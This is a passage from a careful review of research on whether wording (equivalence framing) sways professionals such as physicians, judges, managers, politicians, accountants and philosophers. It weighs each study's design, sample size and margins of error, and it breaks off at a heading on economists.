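A study of one carefully chosen case can show that framing effects are possible in medicine, but not how common they are. To address this, Christensen and colleagues (1995) tested 12 medical cases. They found no framing effect among medical students, and an effect among residents and experienced internists in only two of the 12 cases.

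If wording never mattered, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level would still give at least two positive results about 12% of the time, so the effects in two of the 12 cases could be due to chance. The other ten results don't prove that wording was irrelevant in those cases. The experiment is still a useful corrective to the single-case studies. If researchers tend to choose cases that look likely to produce an effect, and journals prefer positive results, then published gaps of 15 to 18 points overstate the effect in an ordinary clinical decision.

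The framing effect can also depend on who the patients are. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Roswarski surveyed 190 physicians and found the usual effect when the patients were people with hemophilia but none when they were intravenous drug users. Physicians who read survival figures made significantly different choices for the two groups. The physicians' attitudes toward the patients may have mattered more than the wording.

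Roswarski also reused the lung cancer problem, but gave all participants life expectancies along with the survival or mortality figures. Psychology students still showed a framing effect, while physicians did not, and the physicians' choices differed significantly from those of every group in the 1982 study. This is some of the better evidence that physicians can resist framing when they have more information. Since the students saw the same data, the extra information alone can't explain the physicians' resistance. Medical knowledge is an obvious possible explanation, but physicians also differ from psychology students in age and many other ways.

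A 1999 systematic review of 12 reports of randomized trials with doctors found similarly mixed results. In simple scenarios, doctors were most favorable when they read relative risk reductions or gains. Several factors weakened the effect, including a risk of harming the patient, existing prejudices about the treatment, clinical experience and cost. The size of the benefit and the type of decision also mattered. Most of these factors give a doctor another basis for the decision, so a doctor who already distrusts a drug, or has seen it injure someone, has less need to rely on a summary's wording.

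The evidence for each of these factors is weak. Only four of the 12 reports compared gains with losses, and the reviewers found many flaws in the methods. Experience is especially doubtful as a protection against framing. It made no significant difference in Geneva, if age is a fair proxy for it, or among the Italian interns and residents. In the 12-case experiment, only the more experienced groups showed any effect.

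Framing has been studied more in patients than in clinicians. A 2003 systematic review, *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference*, covers 40 experiments. Patients were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures rather than mortality figures, close to the ratio of 1.46 in the best-known version of the lung cancer problem (82% against 56%). The effect was weaker in studies that were well designed or that examined actual decisions. The well-designed studies deserve more weight, because chance or poor controls can exaggerate the effect in weak ones.

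Wording can have only a small effect on screening uptake. *Presenting Risk Information*, another review of clinical communication, gives an odds ratio of 1.18 for uptake when messages stress losses instead of gains, which would raise uptake from 50% to about 54%. These messages usually use goal framing, though, so comparing them doesn't strictly test equivalence. The largest effects in that review again came from presenting relative risk.

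### Does the effect reach real patients?

The 1999 reviewers found no study of how framing affects actual clinical practice. The later experiments in Geneva, Italy, Germany and the United States didn't measure this either, because the doctors in them gave only ratings or hypothetical recommendations. No randomized trial appears to have varied the wording given to doctors and measured what they then prescribed. The closest evidence is about what doctors tell patients.

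Siminoff and Fetting (1989), in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied how 100 breast cancer patients and their physicians decided on further treatment. They expected patients to choose more aggressive, nonstandard treatment when physicians described the outcomes negatively, but found no significant link between framing and the treatment chosen, or between framing and patients' acceptance of their physician's advice. They concluded that spoken explanation and more important considerations weaken the effect in real clinics.

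That conclusion is plausible, but the study was a poor test of it. The wording was not randomly assigned. The physicians also tended to describe outcomes in much the same way to every patient, however severe the disease, which left little variation in framing to compare. With 100 patients, the study could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size.

Spoken explanation differs a great deal from a printed vignette. *How Do Physicians Frame Medical Information in Talks With Their Patients?*, a close analysis of conversations between doctors and patients, found no instance in which a physician stated information in its barest form. Even in a remark as plain as "then you can continue with it", the word "then" presents the advice as following from what came before. A patient who hears a survival rate in such a conversation also hears reassurance, warnings and reasons, any of which could strengthen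 or outweigh the effect of the figure.

A Danish trial is the strongest evidence that presentation can affect actual treatment. Between 2009 and 2011, researchers randomly assigned general practices to explain the benefit of statins, which lower cholesterol, in one of two ways. One group of doctors would tell a 65-year-old nonsmoker with high cholesterol, for example, that treatment means about one fewer death per 100 people over ten years. The other group would say that people who take the drug for life live four months longer on average. According to pharmacy records for 240 patients, 25.0% of those who heard the absolute risk reduction collected a statin within three months, compared with 5.4% of those who heard the gain in life expectancy.

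This 20-point gap is about as large as those in the hypothetical studies, so presentation may still matter when the stakes are real. But the trial compared two different summaries of a benefit, not equivalent framings, because a patient can't convert four months of life into deaths per 100 people. Recruitment was also a weakness, since 22 of the 56 doctors who signed up recruited nobody, and the others knew which explanation they would give when they chose whom to invite. And the outcome, whether patients collected a drug, depends on the patient as well as the doctor.

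Recent research on emergency care is also indirect. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 scoping review, lists three studies that report framing. In one, the researchers saw examples in five of ten interviews. The review counts how one team hands a patient over to another as framing, but handovers can differ in content as well as wording. Interviews can show that clinicians encounter framing at work, but not how often a different but equivalent description would have changed a decision.

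It's hard to know whether vignettes overstate or understate the effect in practice. Doctors at work can check a guideline and will probably read about the same trial several times in different words, which should weaken the effect of any single frame. But fatigue and time pressure, which a mail survey leaves out, might make them more likely to accept a summary as written. The Geneva researchers reasonably argued that their task was realistic in one respect, since doctors do form opinions of new drugs by reading trial results. An opinion doesn't always lead to a prescription, though, and half of the Geneva doctors who read the survival figures might have prescribed the drug anyway once a guideline recommended it.

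A trial could settle much of this by sending practices the same drug bulletin in two equivalent wordings and comparing their prescriptions over the following months. The records for such a trial exist at least in England, where researchers studying doctors' understanding of risk have already examined 304 general practitioners and their NHS prescriptions.

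## Does wording sway judges, managers and financial advisers?

In experiments with no real stakes, judges, politicians, managers and financial advisers all take or approve of more risks when a problem describes outcomes as losses. The effect ranges from a slight shift in ratings among Norwegian managers to a 39-point gap among members of parliament. Differences between the experiments probably explain more of that range than differences between the professions.

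### Two strict tests with judges

Most of the evidence on judges comes from Jeffrey Rachlinski, a law professor, and Andrew Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge. Their 2018 paper, *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, reports eight experiments with 1,186 judges, nearly all of them American. The judges filled in an anonymous questionnaire at training conferences, before a talk with a vague title such as "judicial decisionmaking". Each judge read one of two versions of a case. Nearly everyone at the talks took part, so volunteers with a special interest in psychology are much less of a worry than in the survey of internists.

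Rachlinski and Wistrich describe the two versions of every case as economically identical, but only two of the eight experiments change just the wording. In one, 213 federal judges considered a lawsuit over a vaccine. The manufacturer had to choose between vaccine A, the sure option, and vaccine B, the gamble. Their outcomes were the same as those of the programs in the disease problem. The company chose A, some people died despite taking it, and the plaintiffs argued that the company should have chosen B. The judges were asked which vaccine was the appropriate choice.

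In the other, 113 bankruptcy judges chose between two plans for reorganizing a small business, Hammer Time, Inc. Liquidating it immediately would leave its unsecured creditors $600,000 short. Plan A would repay $200,000 for certain (or, in the other wording, leave $400,000 unpaid), and plan B would have a one-third chance of repaying everything and a two-thirds chance of repaying nothing. Choosing between plans is part of a bankruptcy judge's job, so this is the most realistic of the problems modeled on the disease problem.

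| Case | Chose the sure option, gain frame | Chose the sure option, loss frame | Framing gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 91% (96 of 105) | 74% (71 of 96) | 17 points | 3.8 |
| Bankruptcy | 92% (45 of 49) | 73% (44 of 60) | 19 points | 4.1 |

The judges seem slightly more resistant to framing than general samples when the effect is measured in percentage points, but slightly less resistant when it is measured by odds ratios. General samples show gaps of 22 to 28 points, with odds ratios of about 2.9 in DeKay's replication and about 2.5 when calculated from the percentages in Kühberger's 1999 meta-analysis. The two measures disagree because over 90% of the judges chose the sure option in the gain frame. The judges' gaps also have margins of error of about 10 points for the vaccine case and 14 for the bankruptcy case, and no laypeople answered the same questions. These experiments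 therefore show that the wording affected judges, but not whether it affected them more or less than it would affect other people.

It is unclear why so many judges preferred the sure option, but a general preference for certainty in legal decisions seems a better explanation than deference to someone else's choice. Some judges in the vaccine case may have deferred to the company, since they were reviewing a choice it had already made and the text said that public health experts disagreed about it. But the bankruptcy judges were making the choice themselves, and their answers were almost the same.

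The vaccine case is a flawed test of equivalence because the plaintiffs' argument also changed between versions. In one they complained that 400 more people could have been saved, and in the other that 400 people were left to die, which sounds more like an accusation. The bankruptcy case has no such sentence and produced a similar gap, so the flaw probably matters little.

Rachlinski and Wistrich raise another objection themselves. A judge might read "$200,000 will be paid" as "at least $200,000" and "$400,000 will remain unpaid" as "at least $400,000", which would make plan A better in the gain frame. They can't rule this out for their judges. DeKay's replication suggests that this reading doesn't fully explain the effect, because the effect persisted there when the descriptions were complete.

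### Cases that changed more than the wording

The other six experiments compare a loss with a gain that someone failed to get. They provide evidence about how judges treat losses, but weaker evidence about description invariance.

| What the judges decided | Loss version | Missed-gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a consultant's new pay was "fair" (40 judges) | 7% pay cut, no inflation: 45% ruled for the consultant | 5% raise, 12% inflation: none did |
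| Damages against a flooring contractor who abandoned a job (about 250 judges) | He left to avoid losing $1,000: average $8,000 | He left to earn $1,000 more: average $10,400 |
| Whether to cancel the sale of a misidentified video game (51 judges) | Buyer paid $38,000 for a $1 game: 82% would cancel | Seller took $1 for a $38,000 game: 41% would cancel |
| Whether a college discriminated by age (146 judges) | It dismissed the man: 30% ruled for him | It didn't hire him: 14% ruled for him |
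| Damages for blindness after a hospital's mistake (199 judges) | He lost his sight: median $2.5 million | He failed to regain it: median $1.5 million |
| Whether an agency fairly canceled a developer's water rights (204 judges) | He owned the rights: 76% sided with the agency | He had an option to buy them: 87% did |

In most of these cases, a judge could give a good reason for answering the two versions differently. A buyer who paid $38,000 for a worthless game may have dealt with a dishonest seller. A man who has just lost his sight has to adapt to blindness, while a man who has been blind for four years has already done much of that. Rachlinski and Wistrich discuss several of these objections and reply that each explains only one case, whereas all eight cases contrast losses with gains. That is a fair argument that judges care more about losses, but it doesn't show that they answer the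 same question differently when only the words change.

The pay dispute comes closest to equivalence, but isn't exact either. A 5% raise during 12% inflation reduces purchasing power by about 6%, not 7%. A consultant with a fixed mortgage would also prefer the raise, because inflation doesn't increase the mortgage payment. These differences seem too small to explain why nine of 20 judges ruled against the pay cut and none of 20 ruled against the raise. With only 20 judges in each group, however, the true gap could be much smaller than 45 percentage points.

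Framing had the smallest effects in the contractor and water cases. The difference in damages against the contractor narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also less dramatic than the reaction of laypeople in the study that inspired the case, though the tasks don't match because the laypeople imagined being the victim. In the water case the gap was 12 points. Rachlinski and Wistrich point out that judges could easily decide that case by deferring to an expert agency during a drought. Contract law also gives judges a rule for calculating damages that ignores the contractor's motive. Both results fit the evidence from medicine, where framing seemed to matter less when doctors had some other basis for a decision.

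Rachlinski and Wistrich also describe two of their earlier studies. In one, from 2001, they asked judges about settling a $200,000 copyright case. Each side had a 50% chance of winning and would pay $50,000 in legal fees if the case went to trial. (Above the Law, a legal news site, gives the sample as 167 federal magistrate judges.) Some judges advised a plaintiff who could accept $60,000, and others advised a defendant who could settle for $140,000. Both offers were $10,000 better than the average result of a trial, but 40% of judges favored settling for the plaintiff and only 25% for the defendant. The gap was smaller than among other people who had considered similar problems, which is some evidence that judges resist framing. However, this is not an equivalence framing effect, because the two versions put the judge on different sides of the case. Lawyers may have similar difficulties.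 In *How Lawyers' Intuitions Prolong Litigation*, Wistrich and Rachlinski (2013) name framing among the reasons that some lawsuits settle later than they should.

In the other earlier study, 38 administrative law judges in New York City considered whether a rent policy was fair. Of the judges who read about a $50 surcharge for paying by credit card, 47% called the policy unfair, compared with 5% of those who read about a $50 discount for paying cash. The two policies are equivalent if the listed rent is $50 higher in the discount version. If the listed rent is the same in both, the surcharge policy costs every tenant $50 more, and the judges would have had a reason to dislike it. The 42-percentage-point gap is also very imprecise, because only about 19 judges read each version.

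Judges can see that two wordings are equivalent when someone points it out. During a Supreme Court hearing on a New York law that banned card surcharges but allowed cash discounts, Justice Breyer readily recognized that surcharges and discounts were economically the same. The administrative law judges each saw only one policy, so they had no comparison that might have led them to the same conclusion.

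### Managers and financial advisers in Norway

The best recent evidence on managers and financial advisers comes from four experiments with preregistered hypotheses and analysis plans, reported in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025). Mayiwar recruited 1,337 Norwegians and adapted the disease problem to their work. Financial advisers at a large trade union chose between pension investments. Leaders at a local government and at a hospital chose between plans for layoffs, a concern at the time because of the COVID-19 pandemic. A broader group of employees and leaders, recruited mainly through LinkedIn, considered a salary negotiation.

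Everyone answered both versions in random order, rating their preference from 1 (strongly for the safe option) to 9 (strongly for the risky one).

| Group | Average rating, gain frame | Average rating, loss frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 financial advisers | 3.16 | 3.48 | 0.32 |
| 237 local-government staff, mostly leaders | 4.30 | 4.70 | 0.40 |
| 239 hospital staff, mostly leaders | 4.11 | 4.44 | 0.33 |
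| 590 employees and leaders elsewhere | 3.28 | 3.61 | 0.33 |

All four groups gave ratings closer to the risky option in the loss frame, and the differences were statistically significant but small. Every average stayed on the safe side of 5. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the spread of the ratings, was only about 0.15 to 0.18, compared with estimates of 0.31 to 0.60 for general samples.

Professional experience can't be credited with all of that difference. Mayiwar's participants each saw both versions, which probably reduced the effect, whereas each judge saw only one. The mixed group shifted about as much as the specialists, even though its problem wasn't tied to anyone's job. A between-subjects version of Mayiwar's study that also gave the same problems to laypeople would show whether advisers and managers are harder to sway.

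A second analysis, in which Mayiwar calculated Bayes factors, makes the evidence look weaker. Bayes factors compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They slightly favored no effect in the three specialist groups and slightly favored an effect in the mixed group. The evidence probably looks weaker because the calculation assumed that any effect would be medium-sized, which counts against a small one. All four separate samples moved in the same direction by nearly the same amount, which is more persuasive than the result from any one of them, so the effect is probably real but small in this design.

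Individual ratings also changed more than the averages show. Among the financial advisers, the correlation between a person's two ratings was only 0.36, and the averages and spreads imply that a typical adviser's ratings differed by about two points between versions. Many advisers must have become more cautious in the loss frame while others took more risk. Some of these differences would surely have appeared even if the advisers had answered the same version twice.

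### Deciding for someone else

Professionals mostly decide on behalf of other people, which could plausibly make them less susceptible to framing, because a person who won't bear a loss may fear it less and think about it more calmly. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite research in which framing had less influence on decisions made for others. They therefore found it remarkable that framing influenced the judges in their own research, who had nothing to gain or lose personally.

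Mayiwar tested the theory directly by randomly assigning participants to choose for themselves or for someone else, who was a client in the advisers' experiment and a colleague in the other three. Average ratings across both frames differed little between the two conditions. Advisers averaged 3.45 when choosing for themselves and 3.19 when choosing for a client, and the difference was 0.05 or less in each of the other three groups. None of the four experiments found a statistically significant difference in the framing effect between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else.

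Advisers who chose for a client reported relying less on intuition, as the theory predicts, but they were no less sensitive to the frame and, if anything, more so. The reported averages and correlations imply a difference between frames of about 0.1 for advisers choosing for themselves and 0.6 for those choosing for a client, because the second group was more cautious in the gain frame. This gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it does not support the idea that acting for a client protects an adviser from the wording.

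The experiments had enough participants to detect whether the framing effect reversed when people chose for others. Mayiwar acknowledges that they had too few to detect whether it only shrank or disappeared. Two earlier meta-analyses found little or no average difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others, though the difference varied widely between settings. Professionals who act for others therefore probably still respond to wording, though perhaps somewhat less in some settings.

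### Elected politicians

The most useful comparison with the public comes from politics, because politicians and citizens answered the same question. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave several decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The paper's supplement, *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*, reports responses to the disease problem from 154 politicians and from 1,557 adults surveyed online in the same countries.

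| | Politicians who gambled: gain frame, loss frame | Gap | Citizens who gambled: gain frame, loss frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three countries | 41%, 80% | 39 points | 36%, 71% | 35 points |
| Belgium (82 politicians) | 41%, 83% | 42 points | 32%, 74% | 42 points |
| Canada (43 politicians) | 34%, 79% | 45 points | 37%, 72% | 35 points |
| Israel (29 politicians) | 53%, 69% | 16 points | 39%, 66% | 27 points |

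(The percentages are estimates from a statistical model.)

Politicians were about as susceptible to framing as citizens. The effect among politicians has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so its four-point difference from the effect among citizens could easily be due to chance. The national samples of politicians are too small to compare with one another, but the combined sample is large enough to rule out that political experience removes the effect.

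The citizens' gap of 35 points is also well above the usual 22 to 28. Without the citizens' result, a reader might compare the politicians with the usual range and conclude that they are unusually easy to sway. The judges' gap of 17 to 19 points could make them seem unusually hard to sway, but nobody knows how laypeople would have responded to the vaccine or bankruptcy case.

The politicians' problem was less tailored to their work than the judges' problems were. *Online Appendix for "Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior"* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019) reproduces the text. Some politicians read that they sat on the health committee that would vote on the programs for their own country, while others imagined an outbreak in Germany. The text also rounded the probabilities to 33% and 66%. With these figures, the gamble saves an average of 198 people in the gain frame, against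 200 for the sure option, but in the loss frame an average of 396 people die, against 400. The rounding breaks the equivalence and slightly favors the predicted result, but a difference of a few lives can't plausibly explain a gap of 39 points.

### Was anything at stake?

All of these decisions were hypothetical. Mayiwar notes that one of the earlier meta-analyses found no difference between real and hypothetical decisions, but that analysis compared choices for oneself with choices for others, so it doesn't establish that framing effects are just as large when the consequences are real.

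Rachlinski and Wistrich cite an experiment in which professionals had money at stake. A school district offered some teachers an 8% bonus if their students' math scores improved, and the offer had little effect. Other teachers received the bonus at the start of the year and had to return it if scores didn't improve, and their students did much better. This is good evidence that the prospect of a loss can change how people do their jobs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the second group actually held the money during the year. A closer test of wording involved economists paying a conference fee. Organizers described the fee as including either a discount or a penalty, and the description swayed graduate students but not professors.

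Framing might have less effect in a contested trial than in these questionnaires, because the judge has a much fuller record and each side's lawyer can restate what the other has said. Rachlinski and Wistrich doubt that this reliably cancels out the framing. They say that at least one side has no lawyer in about a third of cases, and that lawyers who are influenced by the frame themselves may not notice that they need to offer another. Judges also decide some matters, such as applications for search warrants and wiretaps, after hearing from only one side. Those decisions have real consequences, but the judge may read only one description of the facts, as in the questionnaires.

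## Are experts less affected than other people?

An experiment can show that expertise protects people from framing only if it gives experts and other people the same problem. Few of the studies of doctors, judges and managers did so. Framing affected doctors and patients in Geneva nearly equally, as it did politicians and citizens in three countries. But doctors and politicians can do their jobs well without being especially good at probability, and most have probably never studied framing. There is more reason to expect accountants, philosophers and economists to resist it. Accountants and philosophers are about as easy to sway as other people, but weaker evidence suggests that senior economists and highly ranked tennis players are much harder to sway.

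### Two predictions

Dual-process theory, which Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, divides thinking into quick, intuitive responses (System 1) and slower, deliberate reasoning (System 2). In its simplest form, the theory attributes framing effects to System 1. The word "die" prompts an intuitive preference for the gamble, which people can override by using System 2 to work out how many would survive. They should be more likely to do so if they have high numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, or high cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it. People high in both should show little or no framing effect.

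Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, predicts that framing effects will persist in experts. In this theory, people represent a problem in several ways at once. A verbatim representation contains the exact numbers and a rough calculation of the averages, while gist representations contain the simple meaning. Adults usually decide by the simplest gist that separates the options, and experts rely on gist at least as much as novices do, because experience teaches them to recognize the essential meaning of a situation. If the theory is right, framing effects are a by-product of mature thinking, so better arithmetic won't remove them.

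In the disease problem, the simplest gist is a contrast between some people and no people:

| | Sure option | Gamble | Gist favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | some people are saved | some people are saved, or nobody is | sure option |
| Loss frame | some people die | some people die, or nobody does | gamble |

Saving some people is better than perhaps saving none, and nobody dying is better than some people dying, so the preference flips when the wording changes. The more exact representations don't prevent this. The averages are equal, and a looser comparison of "more" and "less" doesn't favor either option, because the gamble offers more lives at a lower probability.

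Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that people's choices should change if the text of the gamble leaves out the zero outcome it normally includes, such as "a two-thirds chance that nobody is saved". Without it, readers see both options as saving some people. Under expected utility theory and prospect theory, the zero outcome adds nothing to the gamble's value, so leaving it out shouldn't change anyone's choice. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, cite earlier experiments in which dropping the zero outcome often left people indifferent between the options.

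The two theories also make different predictions about children. If weak reasoning caused the effect, young children should show it most strongly. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the effect emerges as children get better with numbers, and Reyna and colleagues cite meta-analyses that support this prediction.

There was already some evidence that numerate people can be more biased than others. In one experiment, some people rated a bet with a 7/36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise no payoff. Others rated the same bet, except that they would lose five cents if they didn't win. The second bet is slightly worse, but people liked it much better, apparently because $9 looks large next to five cents. The difference was bigger among more numerate people. The bets differ, so this isn't an equivalence framing effect, but it suggests that people who pay more attention to numbers can be more easily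 misled by a comparison between them.

### Accountants

Reyna and colleagues tested the predictions on 259 certified public accountants, whom they recruited at continuing-education sessions, and on 648 college students. The accountants had practiced for 11 years on average. Their licensing exam and daily work involve calculation, and their education usually covers expected utility theory.

Each person answered one problem in the gain frame and another in the loss frame. One problem was about a disease and the other about a business, so nobody saw two versions of the same problem. The instructions also said that every number was exact, so "$10 for sure" couldn't mean $10 or more. This largely rules out the possibility that people read the sure option as a minimum, which Rachlinski and Wistrich couldn't rule out for their judges.

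| | Gambled, gain frame | Gambled, loss frame | Framing gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 42.4% | 78.3% | 36 points | 4.9 |
| Students | 29.6% | 64.5% | 35 points | 4.3 |

The accountants took more risks than the students in both frames, but the wording shifted the two groups' choices by almost the same amount. A test of whether the framing effect differed in size between the groups (the frame-by-group interaction) found no sign of a difference (p = 0.85). Based on the counts, the margin of error when comparing the two groups' gaps between frames is about 9 points, so the accountants' true gap could be up to 8 points smaller than the students', but not close to zero.

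The individual answers show much the same pattern. About 44% of accountants took the sure option in the gain frame and gambled in the loss frame, while 8% did the opposite, compared with 46% and 12% of students. A person who answers this way isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone might sensibly take more risks with money than with lives. But such preferences can't explain the average gap, because Reyna and colleagues varied which problem appeared in which frame.

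Both groups showed slightly smaller framing effects on business problems than on disease problems, but the reduction was no larger for accountants, even though their work might be expected to help. This is only a loose test of professional knowledge, because about 81% of the accountants worked mainly in audit or tax, where the job is mostly to check and report figures. Choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble on behalf of a company is closer to a manager's work.

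**Cognitive reflection.** Participants also took the cognitive reflection test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The best known asks for the price of a ball that is a dollar cheaper than a bat, when the pair costs $1.10. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the right one is five. About a third of each group solved all three puzzles, compared with 17% of the people in 35 earlier samples. If reflection suppressed framing, the gap would shrink as scores rose:

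| Puzzles solved | Framing gap, students | Framing gap, accountants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 points | 33 points |
| 1 | 38 points | 30 points |
| 2 | 36 points | 56 points |
| 3 | 44 points | 25 points |

Among students, the gap grew as puzzle scores rose. Part of the reason may be that students who solved none of the puzzles also answered the framing problems carelessly, since random answers pull both percentages toward 50%. Among accountants there was no clear trend. The accountants with the best scores had the smallest gap, as dual-process theory predicts, but there were only about 80 of them, and the margin of error on their gap is about 15 points. Even their gap, 25 points, is as large as the usual effect in general samples.

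A smaller experiment is consistent with the student results. Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, measured 86 people's working memory, which is how much information they could hold in mind while doing something else. Those with high capacity showed a pronounced framing effect, while those with low capacity showed none. The small sample probably exaggerates the difference, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that framing effects come from a lack of mental resources.

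The accountants' answers to two other problems show that they did use their numerical skills. The first problem offered a choice between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. The second problem is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. The problems come from the Allais paradox, the classic violation of cancellation. In each, the riskier option is worth $390,000 more on average.

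In the first problem, which offered a sure million, 55% of the accountants took the riskier option, compared with 85% in the second. Among students, the figures were 54% and 90%. So the accountants were inconsistent even when the options' average outcomes differed widely. But more of them gambled in the first problem than in the gain-frame problems (42%), where the average outcomes were equal, and people with the highest reflection scores were the most likely to choose the option with the higher average.

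In the disease and business problems, both options have the same average outcome, so an accountant who calculates the averages still needs another basis for choosing. Numerical skill could still help in a framing problem where one option is clearly better on average. Reyna and colleagues didn't include such a problem, so the framing result may not generalize to one.

After each framing problem, participants rated the strength of their preference from 1 (a guess) to 5 (a strong preference). Accountants averaged 3.33 and students 3.09. The difference came mostly from the loss frame, where accountants averaged 3.42 and students 3.03. The accountants were therefore somewhat surer of their choices, even though the wording affected them as much as it affected the students. Reyna and colleagues treat these ratings as confidence, although having a strong preference isn't quite the same as believing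 one has answered correctly.

The study is good evidence against the simplest dual-process prediction. A more careful version of the theory predicts that reflection helps mainly when people notice that two problems match and can therefore see that their answers conflict. The study put the two frames in unrelated stories, which made the match very hard to notice. The order of the problems made no overall difference to the size of the effect, which suggests that few people noticed it.

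A framing effect among accountants is weaker evidence for fuzzy-trace theory in particular. Prospect theory also predicts this effect, since its value function doesn't depend on people being bad with numbers. The experiments that omit the zero outcome are a better test between the two theories.

Reyna and colleagues used convenience samples and didn't preregister the study, though they did test predictions they had already published. These weaknesses are a reason for caution about the results for reflection scores, which come from many comparisons between small subgroups, but they hardly affect the main result, which is visible in the raw counts. A bigger weakness is that the study inferred the accountants' numeracy from their training and from earlier research. The students also scored well on puzzles that draw on numerical skill, so the study may have compared two quite numerate groups.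 If so, the better argument for its conclusion is that both groups had gaps of about 35 points, well above the usual 22 to 28.

### Intelligence agents

An earlier experiment found that experts were more biased than students. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Reyna, Christina Chick, Jonathan Corbin and Andrew Hsia gave 30 risky-choice problems in gain and loss frames to intelligence agents, college students and adults who had finished college. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The other adults fell in between. When the researchers changed the problems in a way derived from fuzzy-trace theory, the students looked as biased as the agents.

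The agents all came from one unnamed federal agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*. *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students* (Jarrett, 2013) lists 36 agents, 63 students and 54 other adults. About six of the 36 people counted as agents were administrative staff.

Giving each person thirty problems measures individuals much more reliably than giving them one or two, as most framing studies do, but it doesn't make up for having only 36 agents. With groups of 36 and 63, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and a study that small tends to overstate any difference it finds. One agency's staff also can't represent everyone who assesses intelligence.

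The agents may also have differed from the students in ways unrelated to their work, most obviously in age. Xu (2024), in *Increased Age Predicted Increased Susceptibility to the Framing Effect*, a conference poster with 696 participants, reports that older people were more susceptible to all three types of framing it examined. Age or experience could explain the in-between result for the college-educated adults, since Reyna's group had selected those adults to resemble the students in other respects.

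The problems tested whether people who regularly make risky decisions at work respond differently to risky decisions in general. They were about saving lives, as in the disease problem, so they didn't test how agents handle intelligence reports. The accountant study partially replicates this test with about seven times as many professionals, and it found no difference between them and students. The 1998 meta-analysis of framing studies also found no significant difference between groups of participants. The agents' larger effect should therefore count as preliminary, and it is safer to conclude that their experience didn't protect them from framing.

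Fuzzy-trace theory can explain both a larger framing effect in experts than in novices and an equal effect in the two groups, which is a weakness. It would attribute the larger effect to experts relying more on gist, and the equal effect to both groups relying on it. The theory does rule out experts showing no effect, at least on problems where the options have equal expected value but differ in gist.

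### Philosophers who know the problem

Accountants know about probability, but many may never have heard of the disease problem. Philosophers are a useful comparison because their training stresses consistent reasoning, and many of them have studied the problem.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants answered versions of the disease problem in which a disease threatened 800 people or a nuclear meltdown threatened 600. In the first such problem they saw, these were the shares who gambled:

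| | Gain frame | Loss frame | Framing gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points | 7.9 |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points | 6.4 |

The gap between frames was nominally larger for philosophers than for other academics, but the difference could easily be due to chance. That difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the philosophers' true gap could be at most about 3 points smaller than the other academics', and any benefit from philosophical training would be very small. Both gaps were also far above the usual range for general samples, so the other academics' education hadn't protected them either.

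After completing the problems, 62% of the philosophers said they had heard of framing effects and loss aversion before, 26% said they had held a stable opinion about these issues before the experiment, and 13% said they considered themselves experts on them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find a smaller effect in any of these subgroups.

The evidence is fairly strong for people familiar with framing effects but weak for specialists. About 300 philosophers had heard of framing effects, enough to measure the gap between frames to within about 10 points. Only about 65 called themselves experts, which gives a margin of about 20 points, so specialist knowledge could halve the effect without the experiment reliably detecting it. Participants also classified themselves, so some of the "experts" may have known little.

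The same participants also judged trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by causing the death of one. The experiment varied the order of the cases, so it did not test equivalence framing, but it does show how specialists respond to material they know well. Of the professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated two of these cases as morally equivalent when they saw them in one order, and 56% did in the other. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between specialists and the rest was not quite statistically significant, but nothing here suggests that the specialists' views were settled enough to be unaffected by order.

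Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results. They are still inclined to think that at some level of expertise, wording no longer influences people much, though they couldn't find that level.

In the preregistered experiment reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each testing for a different bias. The scenario modeled on the disease problem produced the largest effect, and it was the only one with a significant effect among the philosophers by the usual two-sided test. The average effect across all five scenarios was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not significant.

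Horvath and Wiegmann credit the philosophers with an advantage in one scenario. A man could divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman, and the question mentioned either the five people this would save or the one it would kill. Only the laypeople's judgments differed significantly between the two versions, but a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in the other don't show that the groups differ. The philosophers may well have been less affected by which consequence the question mentioned. However, mentioning different consequences is emphasis framing, so this result doesn't suggest that philosophers can ignore differences between equivalent wordings.

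### Economists and a conference fee

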